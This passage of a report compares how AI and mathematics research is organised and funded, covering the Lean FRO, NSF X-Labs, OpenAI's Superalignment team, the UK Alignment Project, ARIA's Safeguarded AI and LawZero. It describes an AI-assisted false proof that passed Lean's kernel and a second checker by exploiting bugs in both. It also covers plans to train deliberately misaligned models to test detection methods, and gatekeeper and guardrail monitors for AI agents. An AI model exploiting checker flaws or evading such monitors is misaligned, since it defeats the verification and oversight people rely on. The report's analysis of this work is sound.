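The FRO deserves only part of the credit for these results. The AI companies supplied the models and computing power, and volunteers wrote most of the mathematics that the models draw on. But thousands of people now depend on software that one graduate student and his collaborator could not have maintained alone, so the case for a full-time team is strong here even without a comparison group.

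#### A bug in the checker

An error in Lean can affect everyone who relies on it. Its proofs depend on the *kernel*, about 8,000 lines of code that make the final check. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about number sequences, and Lean accepted the disproof because of a bug in the kernel. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) states that a malicious program could have used the bug to "prove" any statement. According to the team's account, which skybrian quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers released a fix one hour after receiving a report.

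De Moura had argued that a false proof was very unlikely to pass several kernels written by different people. The separate checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit the bug in Lean and a different bug in nanoda. Independent checkers protect well against accidents but less well against a person or AI system searching for a flaw in each. The FRO has since made outside checking a priority and plans to include several independent kernels with Lean, along with simple commands for running them all.

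#### Plans and handover

The FRO has not kept to all of its own milestones. Lean FRO (2025) promised a long list of results by July 2026, including a code formatter, a new notation for verifying programs, and a compiler that would store some data more efficiently. In the next plan (Lean FRO, 2026), the team still had to ship the formatter and complete the notation, and it had put off starting the compiler changes until early 2027. It had also started three AI projects that were not in the earlier plan. In one, mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers decide which to accept.

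The new plan covers six months instead of a year because, the team says, its field changes too fast for longer commitments. The team has also declined to build a debugger, which users often request, saying that AI agents are already good at finding bugs. Under a DARPA-style contract, the late items would have counted as missed milestones. The team may well have used its time better by changing course, but a donor would have to know the field well to be sure.

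When its five years end in 2028, the Lean FRO intends to dissolve into a permanent foundation like those that support the Linux operating system and the Rust programming language. By then, too many people will depend on Lean for the work to stop, so the handover mainly has to settle who will fund it and who will make the decisions. Amazon is the FRO's largest single donor, and de Moura is also a senior scientist at Amazon Web Services. Both he and Amazon say that Lean should stay in an independent organization so that outsiders can inspect the tools and the community keeps contributing. A foundation with many modest donors could guarantee that independence more easily than one dominated by a single company.

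### The NSF X-Labs

NSF previewed its program in December 2025 as Tech Labs, then renamed it X-Labs in May 2026 and committed $1.5 billion to it over the next decade. Caleb Watney of IFP used the same name in a proposal for 25 independent laboratories, each with $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years.

Under the NSF solicitation, teams go through the program in stages. In Phase 0, a team gets up to $1.5 million and 9 to 12 months to refine its plan, write milestones and set up an independent organization. NSF then decides whether the team continues to Phase 1, which lasts two to three years and provides up to $50 million a year. After Phase 1, NSF decides whether the team continues to Phase 2. NSF pays for each milestone only after the team has completed it.

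R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* gives a lower figure of $10 million a year for Phase 1 and reports that Phase 2 will follow the same terms. If so, a laboratory that runs for three years in each phase will cost between $60 million and $300 million. The whole $1.5 billion budget would pay for between five and 25 such laboratories.

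The first phase is much cheaper. *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (Zhang, 2025) reported a plan to fund two to four teams per topic in this phase and keep one or two. With the five topics NSF has announced, that would mean 10 to 20 teams and at most $30 million, or 2 percent of the budget. The first phase resembles the pilot projects that preceded large-scale sequencing in the Human Genome Project. It should also make the first go/no-go decision more credible, since rival teams will be waiting for the same money. The second decision will be harder, because by then NSF may have spent over $100 million on a laboratory with no rival in its topic.

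By early December 2026, NSF had not named any teams, although it had hoped to select them in the first half of the year. Phase 0 was due to start in December. The topics are scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, quantum systems, AI for physical systems, biology "from sequence to function", and computation at the limits of physics. R&D World reported shortly after a June 30 webinar that NSF had not said how many teams it would fund or written the criteria for Phase 1, and that its staff answered many questions by saying they would work out the details with each team.

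NSF wants X-Labs to produce technology that is ready for private investors, and its solicitation asks for results beyond papers and datasets. By contrast, some of the best-known products of Convergent's FROs are datasets and free software. Rodriques urged NSF to support work that is "deeply pre-commercial" or open source, since companies and other programs already push hard for commercialization. Under NSF's terms, a project like Lean would have had to argue that free software for mathematicians was a platform for industry, which looks obvious now but would not have in 2021.

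The independence rules may also cause trouble for Convergent's FROs. The original solicitation barred a parent institution from approving a laboratory's spending or sharing its board. NSF wanted to free teams from slow university administration, but Convergent sits on the boards of its FROs and regards this supervision as one of its main contributions. NSF has since softened the requirement to an "assessment" without fixed rules.

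Payment by milestone brings back the problem Convergent had with DARPA-style targets. Teams have some flexibility because they write their own milestones and may ask to renegotiate them. But NSF pays only after a team reaches each milestone, so a new nonprofit with little cash has a good reason to choose safe ones.

Watney told Zhang that the program is not a true experiment unless there is "some way for the thing to fail", and he hopes NSF will check whether the laboratories do better than ordinary grants would have. NSF could start by comparing them with the teams it turns down after Phase 0, which will have worked on similar problems, passed the same first review and written equally detailed plans. Following the rejected teams for ten years, including any that continue on ordinary grants, would give NSF something close to the comparison that the FROs lack. With perhaps ten such teams,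 however, NSF could detect only a large difference.

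## Mission teams and grant programs in AI alignment

AI alignment is not among the topics that NSF chose for its first X-Labs. AI companies do much of the work, and nonprofits, government institutes and university groups that depend on grants do the rest. By a rough estimate, the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 worked on governance and other non-technical questions. Alignment is only part of AI safety, so fewer people work on it, and even 600 is well below the staff of wartime Los Alamos.

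The number of safety papers has grown much faster than the number of staff. Machine-learning conferences published more than a hundred times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019, and many of the authors probably work mostly on other subjects.

### Who pays for what

Who does which alignment work depends mostly on who has access to models. A company team can study its employer's best systems with far more computing power than a university has, and several companies run interpretability teams with this advantage. Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center are independent nonprofits. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has hired more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to leading models, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds outside groups through its Safeguarded AI program.

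The grant programs are small. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, once divided $15.7 million among alignment projects, many at universities, on topics from interpretability to forecasting risks. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists created the AI Safety Fund, which has over $10 million. The fund chose one recent group of grantees from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The nonprofit FAR.AI has $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give away, but it says in *Grantmaking* that it can consider only researchers whom experts nominate, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more.

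Together with OpenAI's Fast Grants and AISI's Alignment Project, these programs total about $84 million over several years, enough to fund roughly two to four focused research organizations. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on alignment, so it is hard to estimate what share of the field's money goes to independent groups.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI tried both a mission team and a grant portfolio on the same problem. It announced the team in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. OpenAI committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the effort.

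Developers align models partly by having people judge the models' answers, which stops working once people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and then run it on vast computing power. The team would first have to align that system. To do so, it would use AI to help people evaluate difficult work, study how models behave on tasks that nobody can supervise, and search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would test its methods by deliberately training some models to be misaligned and checking whether the methods caught them.

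These parts depend on one another, which favors a single team. But Sutskever and Leike's goal was hard to test, whereas Groves could test a bomb by detonating it. OpenAI said that solving the problem would include convincing machine-learning and safety researchers with evidence and arguments.

The team's main paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), tested whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The weak model stood in for people, who will be weak supervisors of superhuman systems. In 2026, after the team had disbanded, Anthropic used teams of AI agents to work on the same problem. Those agents are an early version of the automated researcher that OpenAI had planned to build.

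Some of the team's other ideas survived. Two months after the team ended, OpenAI researchers published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which used language models to find errors in other models' output. In the acknowledgments, they thanked Leike and Sutskever "for their vision of superalignment".

### Why the team ended

Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation the same week. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the ten-month-old team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

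Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Six people familiar with the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team got an ordinary allocation, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more.

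Nobody had defined the promise precisely. One source told Kahn that it could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the rest in the last. Under the third reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little for ten months without technically breaking the promise.

Most of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within days after the staff rebelled, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start.

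OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike in public that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. They put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. On this view, safety researchers should work alongside the people who build the models rather than in a separate team with a distant goal. Lawfare published a harsher interpretation, that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. A preference for testing could explain why OpenAI reorganized the work, but not why it would promise the computing power and then, if Kahn's sources are right, refuse it.

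Many of the people who understood the work soon left. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had gone by August, including the cofounder John Schulman. Accounts differ on when the team ended. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), former employee Rosie Campbell testified in court that she learned only at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband it, along with her own AGI Readiness team.

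OpenAI has continued to move safety work into other parts of the company. In July 2026, it merged safety and research under a new vice president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was preparing to leave (Stan 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither side disputes that separate leaders now handle biological and cyber risks.

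The team had a leader and a goal but did not control its budget. OpenAI could cut its resources at any quarterly review and use the same chips to train commercial models. This was the opposite of a soft budget constraint. Convergent's upfront fundraising protects its teams against such cuts, but an independent team could not have counted on access to OpenAI's unreleased models.

### Fast Grants

OpenAI launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million program, with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who reportedly supplied at least half of the money. The program offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment and would hear back within four weeks of the deadline.

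The suggested topics closely matched the team's own: weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability, and ways for AI to help people evaluate other AI. But OpenAI ran the program as a grant portfolio, asking grantees for little more than a brief email each quarter and public results at the end.

At those award sizes, $10 million would pay for between five and 100 projects. Their combined output is hard to assess because the grants are credited in the acknowledgments of many separate papers. For example, one contributor to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) had a Superalignment grant. That paper is useful to the wider field but far from a method for supervising superhuman AI. A program that recruits newcomers and lets them choose their topics should expect some work to move away from the main goal, and OpenAI wanted new people in the field as well as results.

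This case is not a fair test of either structure. The team lost its leaders and its computing power for reasons that had little to do with how it divided the research, and ten months is a short time to solve a hard research problem. The grants had no comparable crisis because a grant already paid doesn't depend on the next quarter's budget. The two also helped each other. The team posed the weak-to-strong problem, and independent researchers took it up. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* lists a later award to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, who is using weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of superhuman AI in games such as chess and Go.

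### The Alignment Project

The British government's AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. Funders who joined later brought the total to £27 million, or about $36 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Grantees can also get cloud computing, credits for using commercial models, and advice from AISI's alignment researchers.

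More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. They then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a final board made the decisions. About 7 percent of applicants won funding, roughly half the success rate at NIH in 2025.

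Researchers therefore propose the topics, but AISI decides what counts as relevant and helps shape the proposals. This is more guidance than most grant funders give, though nobody has to make the results fit together. An application had to pass every stage, so the project is a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's terms. Its grantees use many different approaches, but they all had to convince the same reviewers.

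The projects still vary considerably. Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, including to the question of what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to steer a model toward safer behavior. A flaw in one of these ideas would be little evidence of flaws in the other two, so they are close to the independent attempts that the allocation formula assumes.

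OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the total. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that AI laboratories are best placed for work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It says outsiders should explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, especially ideas that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. The argument is sensible, but it suits OpenAI, because it leaves the study of the newest models mostly to the companies that sell them. OpenAI says its money did not influence which projects AISI chose.

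It is too early to judge the grantees' results. UK AISI originally said that applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026. It has since closed applications and now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A portfolio can therefore lose its funder's support much as a mission team can. The loss is less visible because nobody resigns in protest, but groups that started together may run out of money at about the same time.

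### The case for an alignment Manhattan Project

Some people think neither company teams nor grants can work fast enough. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Samuel Hammond called for a government program. He expected *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a single system about as capable as a person, to arrive within a few years, and thought normal policymaking was too slow to prepare for it.

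The project would have five functions. Leaders of the top AI companies would share their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. The government would build secure data centers with no connection to outside networks. Companies would have to cooperate on alignment research and train their riskiest models in those data centers. Outside scientists would get access to large models, and government agencies would get computing power for their own models. Companies could continue low-risk work as usual but would have to disclose medium-risk work and submit it to audits.

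Hammond argues that markets leave important safety research undone. A company has little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that is easier to interpret but performs worse, and deliberately training a dangerous model to study it is too risky for a private firm. He cites OpenAI's attempt to explain every neuron in GPT-2, a small early model. The explanations accounted for most of a neuron's behavior for only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or 0.3 percent. Hammond concludes that interpretability needs much more labor.

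Despite its name, the proposal is mainly about central facilities and compulsory cooperation. Hammond would let existing alignment organizations help set research priorities, or even run the project. He suggests funding the work through DARPA-style projects, competitions or focused research organizations. His plan is closer to a directed program with very expensive shared equipment than to Los Alamos.

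Hammond estimated that GPT-4 cost no more than $200 million to train, and thought that several billion dollars would let the government build models well beyond what companies could afford. Two years later, Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that training a model could cost $100 billion by 2027. At close to that price, a government would need far more money to get ahead of the companies, though a few billion dollars would still buy a lot of safety research on existing models.

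### Objections to a single alignment project

The most serious objection to a centralized alignment project is that nobody has a design for it to build. The forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI* considers a project costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and doubts that it would succeed if it began with today's ideas. Conceptual work is hard to divide, so even 40 well-funded top scientists might not solve the problem in a few years. A commenter adds that the two main unknowns for the uranium bomb were how much material it needed and how fast the plants could separate it. Planners could use those two numbers to estimate how long the job would take, but alignment researchers have no equivalent numbers to look for.

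The bomb was less simple than this comparison suggests, because the first plutonium design failed. Hammond's project would also be useful without a design, since it would start by finding out how models go wrong. But the objection is strong against any plan that puts one director in charge of finding the solution. The economic models favor central direction when a project is near its end, and OpenAI says nobody yet knows which approaches to alignment will last. The post recommends using the time before a crisis to narrow the approaches, so that a large project could later scale up the best one. The Human Genome Project's pilot studies served much the same purpose.

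Another concern in the post was that few leading AI scientists would want to join. This has become less of a problem. Sutskever made alignment his main research subject in 2023, and Bengio founded a nonprofit to work on it.

A single project could also reduce the number of independent attempts by drawing away money and experienced researchers, who are scarce. If it hired 300 of the roughly 600 people in technical safety, other groups would lose half their workforce until newcomers arrived. Hammond recognizes the danger of crowding out existing work, so he wants those groups to have a say. A good director could keep several methods going, as the wartime project did to produce bomb material. But the director could cancel any of them, while a researcher with a separate funder can continue with an unpopular idea.

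The third objection concerns secrecy. Chessen and Martell argue that secret, military-style AI development would make the public suspicious, and point out that nuclear power lost public trust in the United States although it caused only 11 deaths there in 70 years. They prefer the model of the Apollo program, which was also huge and government-run but worked in the open. Secrecy harms alignment research more directly, because outsiders can't find mistakes in safety claims they aren't allowed to examine. A classified laboratory would be even more closed than the circles of authors whose drug claims replicated less often. Some secrecy is still reasonable for experiments with deliberately dangerous models, and Hammond would classify only the sites that run the riskiest work.

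### Centralizing the development of AI itself

Many calls for an AI Manhattan Project propose building AI, with safety as one requirement among several. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended such a program to develop AGI. Chessen and Martell were replying to that recommendation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), also warned against such a project in The Economist (listed by CAIS as *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI*, 2025). Some of these objections would not apply to a project that only studied safety.

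Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if Western countries merged their AGI projects into one. Companies would race one another less, but China might speed up in response. A single project would be easier to guard in some ways, but it would also be a more tempting target. It would hold enormous power, with no Western rival to keep it in check. Forethought's best guess is that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of this concentration of power, but it is very uncertain overall.

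The argument about power mostly doesn't apply to safety research. A laboratory that publishes methods for checking models, and has no leading model of its own, gains little control over anyone. One part that still applies is Forethought's point that rival projects employ people with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, such as secretly making a model loyal to a small group. If one government project employed most of the experts who can detect this, few people outside it could check either the project or the companies it worked with.

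The argument about racing applies to a safety project only if the project trains frontier models. Hammond's proposed project would, and he accepts that it might produce a dangerous system by accident. Rivals abroad would struggle to distinguish such a project from an attempt to build AGI first. A project that studied copies of the companies' existing models would be less provocative, but it would still need strong security because it would hold several companies' most valuable models in one place.

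Forethought's worries about bureaucracy and reduced innovation apply fully to safety research. So does its point that competition has some benefits. Companies publish safety work partly to look more responsible than their rivals, and a single project that took over this work would weaken that incentive. Forethought also suggests a narrower kind of centralization, in which one body does only the initial training and safety testing and must share access to models nearly as good as its best with private companies. For alignment research alone, a funder could centralize even less by paying for one secure facility with the models and computing power that no grant covers, and letting independent groups decide what to study there.

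## Guaranteed-safe AI and the Safeguarded AI program

ARIA planned to use both many small grants and one large team in its alignment program, Safeguarded AI, which has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It gave theory grants to many groups, then planned to award £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to one nonprofit for machine learning work. It canceled that award before choosing a winner because it expected general-purpose AI models to acquire many of the same capabilities anyway.

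### The original plan

David Dalrymple, the program's first director, was lead author of the 2024 paper that divided guaranteed-safe AI into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. His plan for the program relied on a *gatekeeper*, a checking system between a powerful AI and the outside world. The powerful AI would stay in a secure facility and design narrower systems, such as a controller for a power grid. A design could leave the facility only with a proof that it met its specification. According to ARIA, working examples were also meant to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only in this way.

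| Part of the program | Intended product | Who would do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs | 22 separate projects |
| Platform | Software to store and check them, with interfaces for human experts | Engineering teams |
| Social questions | Ways for affected groups to decide which risks are acceptable | Economists, lawyers and social scientists |
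| Machine learning | AI that helps write the models, finds proofs and trains controllers | One nonprofit |
| Applications | Products in two to four areas, such as energy or transport | Teams with expertise in each area |

### Twenty-two theory projects

ARIA lists 15 of the theory projects as active and seven as closed. Their leaders work at universities in cities including Oxford, Pisa and Tallinn, at small nonprofits and companies, or independently. The projects use very different mathematics. One studies Petri nets, which are diagrams of how resources move through a process. Another develops certificates for random processes, based on quantities whose expected value never rises.

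ARIA wanted these projects to produce one joint document, a dissertation-length definition of the languages. Under the schedule it published in 2025, the theorists would hand a full specification to the platform's engineers in September 2026. So although the projects look like a grant portfolio, the theory work was part of a directed program, and someone had to make the projects' results fit together.

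This is hard because if 22 groups each kept their own notation, engineers would need translations between 231 pairs. With one common foundation, they would need only 22. ARIA is betting that category theory, the mathematics of how structures combine, can provide this foundation, because differential equations, Petri nets and electronic circuits can all be written in it as diagrams.

ARIA compares its ambition to the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd published in 1970 and others used as the basis for the database language SQL. Codd wrote his paper alone, and a large industry followed, so the comparison supports having a very small group lay the foundation and a wide community build on it. It gives weaker support for asking 22 groups to define the foundation together, although nobody could have known beforehand which of them would make a contribution like Codd's.

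### Why ARIA wanted one organization

The machine-learning team would have trained copies of an existing frontier model for four purposes. The first was to turn human knowledge of a system such as a power grid into a mathematical world model that experts could inspect. The second was to draw correct conclusions from that world model when exact calculation would take too long. The third was to check proposed actions against the safety specification. The fourth was to train a controller that performed well and could switch to a more cautious backup when verification failed.

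ARIA called these objectives interdependent and told applicants not to tackle them separately or one after another. If the team added storms to its model of the grid, for example, the reasoning system would have to handle them and the verifier would need a way to bound their effects. The controller would then have to be retrained, which might reveal that the model was too crude. Separate grantees could work this way only if they constantly exchanged unfinished work.

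ARIA's other reasons concerned misuse, since a system that can model the world and plan within it could also help someone do harm. ARIA therefore wanted strong security and a board whose sole duty was to serve humanity when deciding what to release. It expected the team to work in a secure environment and prevent leaks of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) and specific algorithmic ideas. The theory and tooling work, by contrast, is open source or under a permissive license by default.

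For-profit companies and universities could not host the team, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards for governance and security, but either could set up a separate nonprofit with its own board. Applicants had up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for the organizational ones, such as how to replace board members and how to keep future profits from changing the mission.

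These are good reasons for close coordination and tight security, but they don't strictly require one organization. The Manhattan Project put several sites with different contractors under one security system. That would have been hard to copy with £18 million over two years, since each site needs its own guards, secure computers and managers. The small budget was probably as good a reason for a single team as any that ARIA gave.

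The nonprofit would also have integrated much of the program. ARIA scheduled it to approve the platform's initial requirements in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in 2027.

### Stopping before the award

ARIA split the selection into two phases to reduce the risk of such a large award, and warned from the start that it might choose nobody. In the first phase, it set aside £1 million for up to five teams, each equivalent to one or two full-time people, to spend three and a half months writing a plan. It later reported funding "a handful". Other teams could also apply for the main award, and every applicant had to find other funders who would provide at least £3.6 million if it won.

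Applications were due on October 1, 2025. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select no team. As he recalled in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realized this was possible. The chief executive agreed in a call soon afterward, and ARIA published Dalrymple's explanation on November 28.

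Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showed the same trend over the last four or five models. He now expected many of the capabilities the team would have developed to "come online soon by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable.

ARIA had already required applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could do on each objective, then predict how much the results would improve over two years through their own work and through general progress in AI. Few funders ask for this comparison, though it matters in any field where companies are spending far more than the funder.

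Outside progress can change whether a team is worth funding. Suppose a team costs C and has a probability p of producing a result worth V, and there is a probability q that someone else will produce the same result in time. If the two outcomes are independent, the team is worth funding only when (1 − q)pV is greater than C. A team that costs £18 million and has a 0.3 chance of producing a result worth £100 million meets this condition only if q is below 0.4. At q = 0.5, the expected benefit is £15 million, less than the cost. The rule leaves out the benefit of getting the result sooner, which would favor the team.

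The rule also applies to grants, but a two-year award to one organization depends heavily on the funder's first estimate of q, while a funder making smaller awards can revise its estimate before each one.

ARIA lost little money by stopping at this point, because it had set aside at most £1 million for the plans, less than 6 percent of the main award, and it moved the £18 million into tooling. If ARIA had waited a year, the nonprofit would have had staff, a secure laboratory and outside donors, and the soft budget constraint would have made closing it much harder. Applicants, however, had spent months on plans for an organization that would never exist, and strong teams may be more cautious about ARIA's next large call.

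The decision was also quick because very few people had to agree. That speed would have been a weakness if Dalrymple's forecast had been wrong, because ARIA kept no smaller team working on the four objectives as a backup. The theory grants were at less risk because their mathematics would be useful whichever AI system used it, so ARIA left their contracts, funding and objectives unchanged.

ARIA left the four objectives largely to AI companies, whose budgets are far larger and whose priorities ARIA doesn't set. The nonprofit's cancellation is therefore not an example of a mission team failing, since the nonprofit never existed, or of grants succeeding, since ARIA did not give the objectives to separate grantees.

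### The turn to cybersecurity

Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the program since before its launch, replaced him as director. In the second program thesis, published in May 2026, ARIA also attributed the new direction to its view that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It would work on making society more resilient instead. ARIA had also dropped its planned funding for products in areas such as energy and transport. The original plan had assumed that developers might keep high-risk AI out of general use, and ARIA concluded that this assumption was false.

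The new applications are in cybersecurity. An earlier American program, DARPA's HACMS, had shown that software with mathematical proofs of security could withstand determined attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive. Work on cybersecurity also gives faster feedback than work on power grids, because an expert can attack new software the day it is finished.

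In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for this work. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build important software and prove that it is secure. Each would get £2.5 million to £3.5 million and typically have two to four people. One "red team" would try to break everything the blue teams built. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. *Safeguarded AI*'s original machine-learning team would have built specialized AI, but *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an ARIA essay about the call, invites teams to use "whatever AI and tooling" they can get.

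ARIA is now funding eight projects, more than it had planned, even if one of the eight is the red team. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A team that started on the planned date of September 1 would have finished only one cycle by early December, so it is too early to judge the work. ARIA still accepts applications from new blue teams and reviews them quarterly. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave October 31 as the latest deadline.

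This part of the program is closer to a grant portfolio than the original plan was. The projects don't have to fit together. A secure Android component, for example, is useful even if the project on AI agents fails. ARIA still directs the projects more than most grant funders do, since it approves each team's target at the start of every cycle. It also centralizes the testing, and no organization can serve as both a blue team and the red team. Independent testing matters because a proof covers only what its specification covers, and an attacker may find a method of attack that the specification omits.

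### What AI does to the cost of a proof

Until recently, proofs about software took so much work that few organizations could attempt them. ARIA estimates that seL4, the secure core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found. Anthropic's account, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, gives a slightly lower figure of 20 person-years for seL4. On either figure, 123 comparable projects would once have needed thousands of person-years.

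However, not all the libraries are comparable to seL4. For a library used with RISC-V chips, for example, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That rules out an important kind of bug but doesn't show that the library does everything its users want. The seL4 proof covers the kernel's behavior much more completely. The project is therefore strong evidence that AI has made useful proofs far cheaper, but weaker evidence about how much a proof like seL4's would now cost.

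Dalrymple's forecast looks correct so far for this kind of work. On a benchmark that ARIA cites, off-the-shelf models could already write programs with valid proofs in 2025 for 82 percent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. These results are much weaker evidence about whether general models can accurately model a power grid, which was also part of the canceled team's job. Because ARIA has turned to software, its own program may not test that soon.

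Cheaper proofs make smaller projects feasible. A blue team of two to four people working for 15 months supplies between 2.5 and 5 person-years of labor, less than a fifth of ARIA's figure for seL4, and ARIA expects the team to take on a series of targets. Computing replaces some of the labor. ARIA allows an average of up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, or £1.6 million over eight cycles, which is around half of a typical team's budget. A funder can therefore support several attempts for what one team used to cost.

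These small teams still depend on a few large companies for their models. If a company raised its prices or restricted what its models could do in cybersecurity, several grantees could lose time at once. Independent groups that use the same model may also miss the same errors, although a proof checker will catch any mistake in the proof itself.

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, the scientific director of Safeguarded AI at the time of the 2025 calls, has built his own mission team. He launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. LawZero aims to build Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own and can act as a guardrail for AI agents. This guardrail would have a similar role to the gatekeeper, but its safety would depend partly on how LawZero trains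 it.

In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026), about nine times the award that ARIA canceled and nearly three times the whole Safeguarded AI budget. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero will use the money to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and obtain computing power in Canada from the companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero had already received a Gates Foundation grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms, and in July 2026 it announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA.

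LawZero grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded, and many LawZero researchers have ties there. Bengio directs the science, and Sam Ramadori is executive director. LawZero's *Team* also lists two senior research directors, vice presidents for talent, legal affairs, operations and communications, and a separate board. This is much of the structure that ARIA wanted its applicants to design.

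The main result so far is theoretical. In July 2026, LawZero released a paper with a mathematical framework for a formal safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), states in its title what the argument is meant to establish. The same month, LawZero said it would need NVIDIA's donation to train and evaluate core components at scale. The governments are therefore paying to turn an argument about a design into a working system, and a single team with a lot of computing power should be most useful for that step.

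Progress at AI companies threatens LawZero less directly than it threatened ARIA's planned team. ARIA wanted to adapt frontier models to write world models and proofs, and companies were already making those models better at mathematics and programming. LawZero wants to make a system trustworthy by training it differently, which better commercial models don't automatically achieve. Better models could still make LawZero's work harder, since a guardrail has to understand the plans of the agents it monitors. Companies would also have less need for an outside monitor if they found a reliable way to align their own agents.

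LawZero chose to be a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures" (BetaKit). The governments of Canada and Germany are now among its largest backers, and Canada's AI minister has described the investment as a way to strengthen the country's own AI capacity. A government with that motive may keep paying even if the research goes badly. Both governments promised "up to" a maximum sum, so they could pay less, but stopping a prominent national project would be much harder than canceling a competition that nobody had won.

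### Who could build the world model

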